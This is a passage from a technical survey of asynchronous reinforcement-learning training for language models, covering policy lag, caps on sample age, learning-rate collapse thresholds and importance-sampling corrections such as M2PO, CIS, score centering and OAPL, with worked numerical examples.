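In *synchronous* RL, the sampler writes a whole batch, then waits while the trainer updates the weights. Generating each batch therefore takes as long as its slowest answer. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a training system at the Chinese company Meituan, reports that at step 100 of a synchronous run, the average answer had 3,536 tokens and the longest had 30,720. A slot that wrote one average answer therefore stood idle for 88.5% of the generation phase. Adding GPUs does little to speed up the longest answer, because the sampler still has to write it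 one token at a time.

*Asynchronous* RL runs the sampler and the trainer at the same time on separate GPUs. The sampler keeps generating text with slightly old weights while the trainer computes new ones. *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?*, a blog survey, found that laboratories that publish their weights report two to three times the throughput of synchronous training.

Many systems also load new weights into the sampler in the middle of an answer, which *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) calls an *in-flight update*. The sampler pauses briefly, receives the weights and continues from the same token. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports up to four times the throughput on the same hardware with no loss of accuracy. However, a single answer can then contain tokens from several versions of the model, with the first tokens coming from the oldest weights. DORA avoids this by finishing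 every answer with the weights it started with, which requires running several versions of the model side by side.

### How lag builds up

*Policy lag* is the number of updates the trainer has made since the version of the weights that generated a sample. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) divides it into the lag that builds up while the sampler generates a trajectory and the lag that builds up while the finished trajectory waits in a pool for the trainer.

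Suppose the trainer uses 1,024 trajectories per update and takes 10 minutes per update, while an average trajectory takes 30 minutes to generate. The trainer makes three updates in that time, so an average trajectory is three updates old when it finishes. To keep the trainer busy, the sampler must have 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 trajectories in progress. If each rollout worker can handle 64, it needs 48 workers.

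With 64 workers, the sampler would have 4,096 trajectories in progress and finish about 1,365 every 10 minutes. The trainer can use only 1,024 of them, so the pool grows by 341 per update. After 30 updates it holds about 10,240 trajectories, and each new one joins the back of the queue and waits ten more updates, so the extra workers make the data older without speeding up training.

*Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?* estimates the steady lag by dividing the time per trajectory by the time per update and multiplying by the ratio of rollout workers to training workers. If a trajectory takes three times as long as an update, and there are 48 rollout workers and 24 training workers, the estimate is 3 × 2 = 6. This is too high for the balanced case above, where nothing waits, because the worker ratio is only a rough measure of overproduction. Counting the trajectories in progress and in the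 pool, then dividing by the number used per update, is more reliable.

An average also understates the age of the slowest trajectories. Piché and colleagues calculate the maximum lag from generation by dividing the longest generation time by the time per update and rounding up. An agent that runs programs and waits for their output can take far longer than a model answering a mathematics question. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) cites software-repair tasks that take more than 100 minutes and 80 rounds of interaction. If each update takes 10 minutes, such a trajectory is at least ten updates old when it ends.

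A limit on lag can therefore cancel the benefit of asynchronous training. If the limit is below the steady lag, the trainer repeatedly runs out of acceptable samples and has to wait. In the blog's tests with Qwen2.5-7B, a limit of four updates gave nearly the full speed-up for short answers, but a smaller share of it as answers grew longer.

### How laboratories limit lag

*GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, describes a system in which the sampler receives new weights after a fixed number of updates. The sampler records every version of the weights it used for an answer, and the system drops the answer if the oldest is more than a set number of versions behind the trainer. The team also resets the optimiser whenever the sampler's weights change.

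In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) dropped any answer that more than eight versions of the model had helped generate. They trained a 106-billion-parameter model with 256 prompts and 16 answers per prompt at each step, using 16 nodes for training and 44 for generation. A step took about 1,500 seconds, so an answer had at most a little over three hours before the system discarded it. Without in-flight updates, a step would have taken more than twice as long.

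*Motif 3* (2026) sets a much tighter limit of one step and still corrects the loss for the remaining difference. *Li²SAO* (2026) applies its limit to samples left in the buffer, which would otherwise grow older with every update.

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, restricts the order in which the trainer takes trajectories. *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?* groups this method with the caps on lag. If the trainer always took whichever trajectories finished first, early batches would consist mostly of short, easy tasks and later ones of hard tasks. If it took them strictly in queue order, one slow task would hold up everything behind it. MiniMax's scheduler lets the trainer take any finished trajectory within a window at the front of the queue, for example the first 300 of 1,000. The window moves forward only when the trainer has used the trajectories at its front.

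These limits are in different units. DORA's experiments allow three versions, but the trainer makes 16 updates between versions, so a sample can be 48 updates old. Comparing that figure with *Motif 3*'s one step or INTELLECT-3's eight versions requires knowing how many updates each step contains.

### Training on data 256 updates old

Zheng and colleagues tested much larger lags. They stored each batch of answers for a fixed number of updates and then trained on it once. Each training step made four updates, so the samples were 256 to 259 updates old with a delay of 256, and zero to three updates old in the "fresh" runs. During the first 256 updates of a delayed run, all the data came from the starting model.

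Ordinary GRPO learned more slowly on the old data and ended with lower accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues removed the clip, training on the same data went much better at first, and in some cases matched training on fresh data before it collapsed. The old samples therefore still contained useful information, and clipping had kept the model from using some of it. But clipping had also kept a few tokens with extreme ratios from dominating the gradient, and without it the variance from those tokens eventually made training collapse.

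They examined 90 million tokens from a delayed run of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to see what the clip removed. Tokens with importance ratios further from 1 tended to be those where the model's output distribution had higher entropy, partly because a nearly certain token's ratio usually stays close to 1, as it does with rounding differences between engines. Clipping therefore mainly removes tokens at positions where several tokens were plausible. The words it removed most often included "First", "Thus" and "verify", which begin or redirect a step of reasoning.

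Their replacement, *Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization* (M2PO), sets a limit for the batch instead of for each token. Like GRPO's clip, it acts only on tokens whose probability has already moved in the direction of their advantage. For these $N$ tokens it computes

$$M_2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\log r_i)^2$$

where $r_i$ is the token's importance ratio. If $M_2$ is above 0.04, the method removes the token with the largest squared logarithm, recalculates the average and repeats until it is at or below 0.04. Squaring prevents opposite changes from cancelling. Ratios of 2 and 0.5 have logarithms of +0.69 and −0.69, which average zero, but their squares average 0.48.

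Suppose 1,000 such tokens all have positive advantages, 950 with a ratio of 1.05 and 50 with a ratio of 3. Then $M_2$ is 0.063, and removing 20 of the tokens with a ratio of 3 brings it below the limit. GRPO's clip at 1.2 would block all 50.

The table gives average accuracy over the mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
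| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 33.0% | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

On the 32B model, GRPO clipped 1.22% of tokens on average and M2PO clipped 0.06%, so a very small share of the tokens accounted for much of the lost accuracy.

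The fresh runs in the table used GRPO's clip, so M2PO's lead over them doesn't show that old data is better. Each score also comes from the checkpoint with the best average on the same benchmarks, which favours unstable runs and doesn't show how long they took to reach their peak. The comparison between the two columns of old data is sounder, and M2PO scores higher there for all six models.

How much lag a run tolerates depends on its loss. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a loss without importance ratios between trainer and sampler. With this loss, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base stayed between 46.32% and 46.64% whether the sampler received new weights every 8 updates or every 128. But in the blog's tests, at a lag of only 12, several common ways of capping or masking the ratios eventually failed.

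The same is true of on-policy distillation. *AsyncOPD* (2026) found that training on old student answers did little harm with the forward KL but more with the reverse KL. The forward KL averages over the teacher's probabilities, which stay the same during training, while the reverse KL averages over the student's, which change with every update. For the reverse KL, recomputing the advantage with the current student worked best.

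### Lag and learning rate together

Eight small updates may change a model less than one large one. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, therefore varied lag and learning rate together. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on MATH, using ordinary GRPO. The sampler received new weights every $S$ updates, so the lag rose from 0 to $S-1$ and then returned to zero. Both models gave the same results, shown here as the number of updates before collapse:

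| Learning rate | $S=8$ | $S=16$ | $S=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| $5\times10^{-7}$ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| $2\times10^{-7}$ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| $10^{-7}$ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of $S$ and the learning rate $\eta$. Every run with $S\eta$ at or below $1.6\times10^{-6}$ was stable, and every run at or above $3.2\times10^{-6}$ collapsed. Doubling the interval therefore roughly halves the largest safe learning rate. When a run did collapse, the time depended only on the learning rate:

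$$t_{\text{collapse}}\approx\frac{3.2\times10^{-5}}{\eta}$$

Song and colleagues prove that the error from old samples is at most proportional to how far the weights have moved since the sampler received its copy. With a constant learning rate, that distance is at most proportional to lag times learning rate. To explain the collapses, they add a feedback model. If the error pushes the weights further in the direction they have just moved, and the push is strong enough relative to the gradient noise, the movement sustains itself. The optimiser keeps the size of its steps roughly constant, so the weights move about the same distance per unit of learning rate. The run collapses once they leave the region where the old samples are still reliable.

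A lower learning rate may therefore only postpone the failure. With $S=32$, reducing it from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ extended the run from 32 updates to 320, but the sum of the learning rates over all updates was the same when the run failed. A team that stopped after 300 updates would have considered the second run stable. But reducing the rate a little further, to $8\times10^{-8}$, solved the problem. According to the formula, the 3B model should have collapsed at update 400, but it was still improving after about 1,400.

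The numbers in the table look neat partly because the measurement was coarse. Song and colleagues could record a collapse only when the sampler received new weights, so "32" in the $S=32$ column means that the collapse happened somewhere in the first 32 updates. Most settings used one random seed, although three seeds gave consistent results for the 3B model at $S=32$. In a test of Qwen3-8B at $S=16$, the time to collapse was again inversely proportional to the learning rate, but twice as long as for Llama.

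The boundary, like the timing, varies between setups. Piché and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B stably at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ with 32 updates per batch of samples. The product of interval and learning rate was $3.2\times10^{-5}$, ten times the value at which the Llama runs were already collapsing. With 64 updates per batch, training diverged. They used a different loss and batches of 1,024 answers, and either may have moved the boundary.

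*GAC* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) kept the learning rate fixed and varied only the lag. Qwen3-1.7B trained stably on MATH with fresh samples but collapsed at about step 220 with a lag of 8, step 150 with a lag of 16, and step 130 with a lag of 32. More lag made the collapse come earlier, unlike in the Llama runs. The feedback model is consistent with both results, because lag affects the timing of the collapse until the weights are moving at full speed, but nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

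Xu and colleagues also compared each gradient's direction with the previous one's. With fresh samples, the cosine between them stayed near zero, so successive updates had largely unrelated directions. With a lag of 8, the cosine jumped at around step 180, which was 40 steps before the reward fell. Their method, *Gradient Alignment Control* (GAC), weakens the part of the gradient that repeats the previous one. If the cosine is 0.4 and the permitted value is 0.1, GAC keeps a quarter of the repeated part and all of the rest. If the cosine exceeds a second threshold, GAC skips the update. Across Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, GAC stabilised training and restored accuracy to about the level of synchronous runs.

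The cosine is a less dependable warning of collapse than these runs suggest. In the Llama run with $S=32$ and a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, Song and colleagues saw it fall to the level of a stable run and rise again only near the collapse. A high value is a good reason to stop and investigate, but a run with a low value may still collapse.

### Old samples often come from hard problems

Comparing old and new samples within one run can make lag look more harmful than it is. In DORA's logs, 58.9% of the answers with no lag were correct, compared with 55.6% of those one version old. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of the problems. Harder problems lead to longer answers, which take longer to generate and so are more likely to be unfinished when new weights arrive. The median length was 1,015 tokens for answers with no lag and 1,495 for those one version old.

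Hu and colleagues support this by grouping the problems into bands of difficulty and showing that the gap almost disappears within each band. That test is weaker than it looks, because they defined difficulty by pass rate, the same quantity they then compared. Samples in the same band would therefore have similar pass rates whatever their age. The speed of learning is better evidence. The pass rate on fresh samples rose by only 0.113 percentage points per step, so even weights three steps old should have lowered it by about 0.34 points, a tenth of the observed gap.

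The explanation by difficulty is therefore probably right, but it is about the quality of the old samples, while the experiments with Llama and Qwen3 are about the effect of training on them. A correct answer can still produce a harmful update if the trainer's probabilities have changed. DORA reports that, with a limit of three versions, the reward stayed close to that of synchronous training over 100 steps. This is good evidence that moderate lag did no harm in that setting, though many of the collapses above came after step 100.

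A strict age limit removes hard problems more often than easy ones. It also removes problems of medium difficulty, whose mix of right and wrong answers gives GRPO its strongest signal. *GLM-5* judges an answer's age by its oldest token, which makes the limit particularly strict for long answers.

Li, Ling and colleagues propose a way round this, called PACE. It discards trajectories only when the pool is larger than the trainer needs. If 1,500 are waiting and the target is 1,000, it aims to drop a third, starting with the highest scores. The score counts every update made while a trajectory waited, but discounts those made during its generation when the updated model still gives the beginning of the answer nearly the same probabilities. Suppose one trajectory went through six updates during generation and one while waiting, and its discount factor is 0.1. Its score is 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.6. Another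 that was generated quickly but waited through four updates scores at least 4, so PACE drops it first even though it is newer overall.

In tests on mathematics, PACE scored 18.7% higher than unfiltered asynchronous training after the same amount of time, and it matched synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time. Raising the permitted lag alone still slowed early learning for Qwen3-8B, most clearly at a limit of eight.

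### Choosing a cap

Time spent in the pool is the easiest lag to remove, since it doesn't increase throughput once the trainer is fully occupied. Reducing the number of rollout workers, or moving some of their GPUs to training, may be enough. The cap on sample age still has to allow for the lag from generation. If a run takes 10 minutes per update and its useful tasks last up to an hour, a cap of two updates would discard most of the long ones. It helps to check which problems the discarded trajectories come from before setting the cap.

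The learning rate has to suit the cap on sample age. When the interval between weight copies doubles, halving the learning rate is a sensible start. A few short runs can locate the boundary between stable and unstable learning rates for a particular model and loss, but they must last long enough to expose a delayed collapse. If a run at $2\times10^{-7}$ fails after 300 updates, a run at $10^{-7}$ has to continue well past update 600 to show that it is stable.

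No single age limit fits all runs, because a count of updates doesn't measure how far the policy has moved. In the test by Piché and colleagues, in-flight updates produced a higher maximum lag than any conventional run, yet the effective share of samples after importance weighting was about the same as with eight updates per batch. Most tokens were much newer than the oldest one. A lag of 8 ended one GRPO run at step 220, while M2PO learned from samples 256 updates old. For a large run with an ordinary loss, a cap between one and eight versions is a reasonable starting point, in line with *Motif 3* and INTELLECT-3. If long tasks need a higher cap than proved safe in the short runs, the team has to lower the learning rate or change the loss.

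## Correcting the loss for the mismatch that remains

Matching the inference and training engines more closely and limiting the age of samples bring most importance ratios near 1, but a few remain far from it. Using these extreme ratios unchanged makes the updates very noisy, so most training code shrinks or ignores them, which reduces the noise but biases the updates.

### Five tokens under different rules

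Suppose an answer has five tokens, and the ratios of the trainer's probability to the sampler's for those tokens are 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 6.0. The table shows the factor by which each rule multiplies each token's gradient, leaving out the advantage. The limits are the defaults that Marek and Ryabinin took from the original papers and from verl, the open-source training library.

| Rule | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
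|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact token ratio | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| PPO clip, right answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| PPO clip, wrong answer | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Truncation at 2 (TIS, CISPO) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Masking outside 0.5 to 5 (MIS, IcePop) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Ratio of the whole answer | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| Geometric mean (GSPO), before its clip | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

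With exact ratios, the last token carries 6.0 of a total weight of 9.6, so it dominates the update.

PPO's clip depends on each token's ratio, which is its probability under the model being trained divided by its probability when it was sampled. In a right answer, the clip drops tokens with high ratios, on the assumption that training has already raised their probability enough. In a wrong answer, it drops tokens with low ratios and leaves those with high ratios at full weight, so verl adds a second limit that drops tokens of wrong answers with ratios above 3. The clip introduces bias by discarding some useful updates, and it treats a ratio changed by numerical error the same as one changed by training. In Marek and Ryabinin's runs with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, PPO training collapsed when they quantised the sampler, but not when the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps.

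*Truncated importance sampling* (TIS) keeps every token but caps its weight. Tokens to which the trainer assigns a much higher probability than the sampler does then count for too little, so some drift towards the sampler remains. CISPO also caps weights, but its cap applies to the ratio between the current trainer and its older version. *Masked importance sampling* (MIS) removes the tokens whose weights TIS would cap, on the assumption that an extreme ratio is more likely to be an error than information. The trainer therefore can't learn anything from those tokens. IcePop is a version of MIS.

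The ratio for the whole answer is the product of the five token ratios, 3.24. It also corrects for the prefixes, but it varies enormously for long answers. Capping it at 2 would give every token a weight of 2, and masking at the same limit would discard the whole answer.

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (GSPO) instead takes the geometric mean of the ratios, here the fifth root of 3.24, or about 1.27. This keeps the variance low, but the mean is not the weight that importance sampling requires. For 1,000 tokens that each have a ratio of 1.01, the correct weight is about 21,000 and GSPO's is 1.01. GSPO then clips the mean to between 0.9997 and 1.0004. The five-token answer's mean is above this range, so GSPO would drop all its tokens from the gradient if the answer were right and keep them all if it were wrong. Even if only one token in a right answer has a ratio of 6.0 and the rest have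 a ratio of 1, the mean exceeds the limit unless the answer has at least about 4,500 tokens.

Many systems use both TIS or MIS for the difference between the engines and PPO's clip for the change in the trainer's weights since the batch was generated.

### DeepSeek's mask for wrong answers

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a mask that applies only to answers with a negative advantage. With $p$ for the trainer and $q$ for the sampler, it drops such an answer of $T$ tokens if

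$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{q(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}>\delta$$

The left-hand side is the negative logarithm of GSPO's geometric mean. For the five tokens it is −0.24, so the rule keeps the answer despite the ratio of 6.0. If the last ratio had been 0.2, the value would have been 0.45, and a threshold of 0.1 would have removed the answer. The mask removes wrong answers that the trainer has become unlikely to write, where the unbounded penalty described earlier is most harmful. Because $q$ is the probability that the inference engine returned, the rule accounts for both policy lag and differences between engines.

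DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, while mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it. The mask leaves some wrong answers unpunished, which biases training towards leniency, but DeepSeek found that it stabilised some otherwise unstable training. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* uses a gentler correction for wrong answers, capping their whole-answer ratio at 1, and gives right answers a weight of 1.

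DeepSeek also corrects a mismatch that comes from the sampling settings. Top-p sampling removes the least likely tokens and rescales the rest. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 and the sampler removes the third, it draws the first with probability 0.63. The trainer still gives that token 0.60, so the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's is 0.95 even though their weights are identical. DeepSeek records which tokens the sampler removed and removes the same ones in the trainer, which brings the ratio back to 1.

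Laboratories have adopted different rules. DeepSeek trained V3.2 with GRPO's clip, the mask for wrong answers and replayed expert routing. MiniMax introduced CISPO with its M1 model. The Ling team introduced IcePop and later switched to KPop, which masks a token when the KL divergence between the two engines' probabilities for it is too large.

### Setting the cap in log-odds

A fixed cap flags a ratio of 6.0 and allows a ratio of 1.2, even though both can reflect about the same disagreement between the engines. Suppose the trainer gives one token a probability of 0.96 and the sampler gives it 0.80. The ratio is 1.2, but the odds are 24 to 1 in the trainer and 4 to 1 in the sampler, a factor of 6. For a second token with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.01, the ratio is 6.0 and the odds differ by a factor of 6.3.

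Yu and colleagues, whose measurements showed that differences in log-odds hardly depend on a token's probability, therefore cap the factor between the odds. Their *calibrated importance sampling* (CIS) gives each token the weight

$$\min\!\Big(\frac{p}{q},\;1+\lambda\,(1-p)\Big)$$

With the paper's setting of $\lambda=2.3$, CIS cuts the first token's weight from 1.2 to 1.09 and the second's from 6.0 to 3.16. TIS would leave the first at 1.2 and cut the second to 2. CIS sets no lower limit on the weights, because ratios above 1 produced 99.96% of the variance. Its cap stops tightening once $1-p$ falls below 0.005, because beyond that point it would only trim rounding errors in the stored probabilities.

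A badly placed cap can be far worse than no correction. On Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, CIS averaged 34.8% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 31.0% for training without any correction. Adding a lower limit to CIS reduced the average to 6.0%. A fixed cap of 1.13, which truncates about as many tokens as CIS, gave 8.9%.

The full comparison covers three mixture-of-experts models, all trained on GSM8K:

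| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| TIS | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| IcePop | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| GSPO | 28.9% | 36.5% | 69.2% |
| CIS | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

CIS is ahead on all three, but its lead over IcePop on the first model is about as large as the variation between random seeds. Yu and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ on that model and those benchmarks, and every other positive value they tried scored below IcePop. The idea behind the cap is sound, but the table is weak evidence that CIS is the better choice.

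GSPO ranks last on the first model but is the best of the older methods on the third. In its original form, it compares the trainer with an earlier version of the trainer, so it doesn't account for the difference between engines. That could explain its failure on the first model but not its good scores on the other two, although the older methods score so closely there that their order means little.

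### Subtracting the expected score

Any cap on the ratios brings back some of the drift term. Marek and Ryabinin's *score centering* removes that term without using ratios. For each token it replaces the gradient of the log-probability, $s$, with

$$\tilde s=s-\bar s,\qquad \bar s=\sum_v q_v\,\nabla_\theta\log p_v$$

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. In the earlier two-token case, the average gradient on A's logit was 0.1. Subtracting it from the gradients of 0.5 and −0.5 leaves 0.4 and −0.6, which cancel at the sampler's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The correction depends only on the prefix, so a rare token cannot make it explode.

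Computing $\bar s$ exactly requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary. For Qwen3, these probabilities take up about 608 kilobytes per position, or 20 terabytes for 1,024 answers of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most likely tokens and fill in the others from the trainer's distribution, rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. Storing either 128 or 32 tokens matched the exact version in every setting they tried. Training time stayed within 1% of the other methods.

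With the 0.6-billion-parameter model and an 8-bit sampler, score centering did best, with or without importance weights. The tests with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base used three levels of quantisation. With an FP8 sampler, even uncorrected training was stable and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. When Marek and Ryabinin also cut the stored attention results to 4 bits, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps and MIS collapsed later, while score centering reached 52% and TIS 51%. At the most severe level, score centering reached 30% and TIS 12%, and no other method reached 5%.

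So score centering has a clear advantage only when the mismatch is worse than most teams would tolerate. The 30B runs also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and many of the rival methods were run only once. Score centering is weaker on old samples because it still averages over the sampler's choices when it measures which tokens earned the reward. When the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, score centering worked best combined with TIS or MIS. Marek and Ryabinin recommend this combination whenever the trainer can move far from the sampler between weight updates.

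In their results, TIS did better than masking, whereas Yu and colleagues found that IcePop did better than TIS on one model and about the same on another. The kind of mismatch probably explains the difference. Heavy quantisation affects many tokens, so masking discards much of the signal. At ordinary precision, a swap of experts occasionally produces extreme ratios, which masking removes with little loss of signal. TIS results also varied widely between seeds on Yu and colleagues' weakest model, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

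### Adding randomness to the correction

*Selective importance sampling* (SIS), from *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), tries to turn some of the sampler's tokens into on-policy ones, using an idea borrowed from rejection sampling. At each position, it finds the largest ratio among the sampler's ten most likely tokens, then accepts the drawn token with a probability equal to that token's ratio divided by the maximum. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, and rejected tokens keep their ratio as the weight.

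In the two-token case the ratios are 0.83 for A and 1.25 for B, so the software always accepts B and accepts A two-thirds of the time. The accepted tokens are then evenly split between A and B, as if the trainer had drawn them. Li and colleagues conclude that the method adds no bias, but that holds only for the accepted tokens. The rejected tokens are all A, with a weight of 0.83, and under a constant reward they leave a push of 0.083 on A's logit. The push was 0.1 without correction and zero with ordinary importance weights.

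SIS still improved scores. On four mathematics benchmarks, it raised the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 49.1% to 52.6% with GRPO, and from 51.2% to 55.1% with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit. CISPO alone reached 54.4%. The gain may come from the fact that an accepted token has a weight of 1 and so is not clipped, much as CISPO keeps tokens that PPO would drop. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, DAPO collapsed when used by itself, and SIS combined with replayed expert routing gave the most stable training. SIS adds about 1% to the time of each step.

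In *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add small random values to the input of every layer of the trainer during each update, at a scale learned in training. The ratio then compares this noisy trainer with the ordinary sampler, so a single ratio covers both lag and engine differences. They reason that engine mismatch acts like small noise inside the network and produces extreme ratios where the policy is so sharp that tiny disturbances change its choices. Training under noise favours flatter regions, where such disturbances have less effect. The noise has to be large enough to cover the mismatch but small enough not to distort the policy.

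On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 37.9% with this method, 36.4% with token-level MIS and 35.8% with GRPO. On Qwen3-4B, a version of the method with whole-answer ratios scored 67.5%, compared with 66.2% for GRPO and 65.3% for MIS, so on this model MIS did worse than no correction for the engines. Late in the smaller model's training, GRPO's gradient norm and its KL divergence between sampler and trainer spiked and its reward collapsed, while all three stayed steady with the noise.

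### Training without importance weights

Ritter and colleagues drop the weights and use the sampler as an anchor. Their method, OAPL, starts from the goal of raising the reward while paying a penalty of $\beta$ times $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{trainer}\,\|\,\text{sampler})$. The best policy for this goal multiplies the sampler's probability of each answer by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. OAPL moves the trainer towards that policy by least squares:

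$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\beta\log\frac{p(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)}-(R_i-\hat V)\Big)^2,\qquad \hat V=\beta\log\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{R_i/\beta}$$

For four answers with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 and $\beta=1$, $\hat V$ is 0.62. The loss is lowest when each right answer is 1.46 times as likely as under the sampler and each wrong one is 0.54 times as likely. If an update moves a probability too far, the next one moves it back, whereas PPO's clip would only stop moving it further. The loss uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, so even a ratio of 21,000 enters as about 10.

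Ritter and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics with OAPL, refreshing the sampler every 50 updates. OAPL beat importance-weighted GRPO on three competition benchmarks, although GRPO's samples were at most one update old. It also learned stably with a refresh every 100 updates. For programming, they used two fixed batches of answers, a lag of about 400 updates. The model matched DeepCoder, a public model trained with a variant of GRPO, after about 200,000 sampled answers instead of 650,000. The programming result comes from the best of four checkpoints, which makes it look slightly better than it is, but it is still strong evidence that very old samples can be useful with a suitable loss.

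Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, give a reason to expect this of simpler losses too. They start from a similar goal, with the penalty measured from the current policy. Under the best policy, any two answers to the same prompt must have the same value of the reward minus the penalty coefficient times the log of the ratio of new to current probability. They turn this condition into a squared loss over pairs of answers. One gradient step on that loss is REINFORCE with the group's mean reward as the baseline, and the derivation doesn't require the answers to come from the current policy.

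The derivation does not guarantee a good result, as their own example shows. Three actions earn 0, 0.8 and 1, and a fixed sampler chooses them with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. With the average reward of 0.58 as the baseline, the expected gradients for the three logits are −0.174, 0.132 and 0.042. The second action's logit rises fastest because the sampler chooses that action most often, and training converges on it even though the third action earns more. Exact importance weights would prevent this. If the trained policy starts with equal probabilities, the weighted gradients are −0.20, 0.07 and 0.13, so the third action's logit rises fastest.

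In tests with Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, Yao and colleagues found that removing the weights from GRPO while keeping the clip barely changed the results. Training collapsed when they removed the clip too. Widening the clip's range from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3.0 sped up learning without loss of stability, except when all the data came from the starting model.

This is compatible with Li and colleagues' table, although Qwen3-8B-Base scored 47.3% there without weights and 49.1% with GRPO. Their version without weights also had no clip, while Yao and colleagues still used the ratios to decide which tokens to drop. Most ratios that survive a clip are close enough to 1 for the weights to make little difference. Yao and colleagues' off-policy data also came from older versions of the model, whereas the runs in which weights helped most had heavily quantised samplers. Together, the results suggest that a team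 with closely matched engines can do without weights if it keeps some limit on the updates.

### Hidden pessimism

Moonshot and Meta use related losses. Moonshot trains its Kimi models with group-relative REINFORCE plus a penalty on the squared log-ratio. Meta's AsymRE lowers the baseline below the group's mean reward. Yao and colleagues show that this is equivalent to adding some imitation of the sampler.

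Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, show that OAPL's loss has the same form as Kimi's and differs only in the baseline. They then work out which policy such a loss really aims at. If $\rho$ is an answer's target probability divided by its probability under the sampler, and $A$ is its reward minus the baseline, then

$$\log\rho+\tau\rho=\frac{A}{\beta}$$

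where $\tau$ takes whatever value makes the target probabilities add up to 1. With $\tau=0$, the target is the exponential one from OAPL's derivation. A positive $\tau$ makes the target more cautious, which they call pessimistic, and a negative $\tau$ makes it more aggressive.

Suppose the sampler solves a problem 10% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.2. Under the exponential target, the success rate would be 94%. With the mean reward as the baseline, $\tau$ is about 0.49 and the target success rate is 57%. Lowering the baseline by another $\beta$ reduces it to 36%. A more conservative target keeps the model from concentrating on a few lucky answers in a small sample, and repeatedly refreshing the sampler can still raise the success rate further.

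Sakhi and colleagues proved that estimating $\hat V$ from a finite group makes OAPL's target aggressive. They then compared OAPL with the lowered baseline on Qwen3-8B, using groups of four answers. At a lag of 32, OAPL's entropy collapsed when $\beta$ was small. At longer lags, up to 256, it either collapsed or grew erratically. The lowered baseline stayed stable throughout.

Ritter and colleagues, whose runs were stable at lags of 50 to 400, used a different version of the method. They computed $\hat V$ with one value of $\beta$ and used another in the squared loss. According to Sakhi and colleagues, the first was much larger, which brings $\hat V$ close to the mean reward and moves the target to the cautious side. Sakhi and colleagues used a single value for both in their own OAPL runs. This difference explains the apparent conflict well, and it makes the second $\beta$ an essential part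 of OAPL. Running both versions in the same code would settle the point.

### Which policy should improve?

Importance weights estimate the gradient that would improve the trainer's policy, and they treat the sampler as a source of error. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, object that users get their answers from an inference engine, so the sampler's policy is the one that has to improve. They divide its change in expected reward $J$ into three parts, with $p_k$ and $q_k$ for the trainer and the sampler at step $k$:

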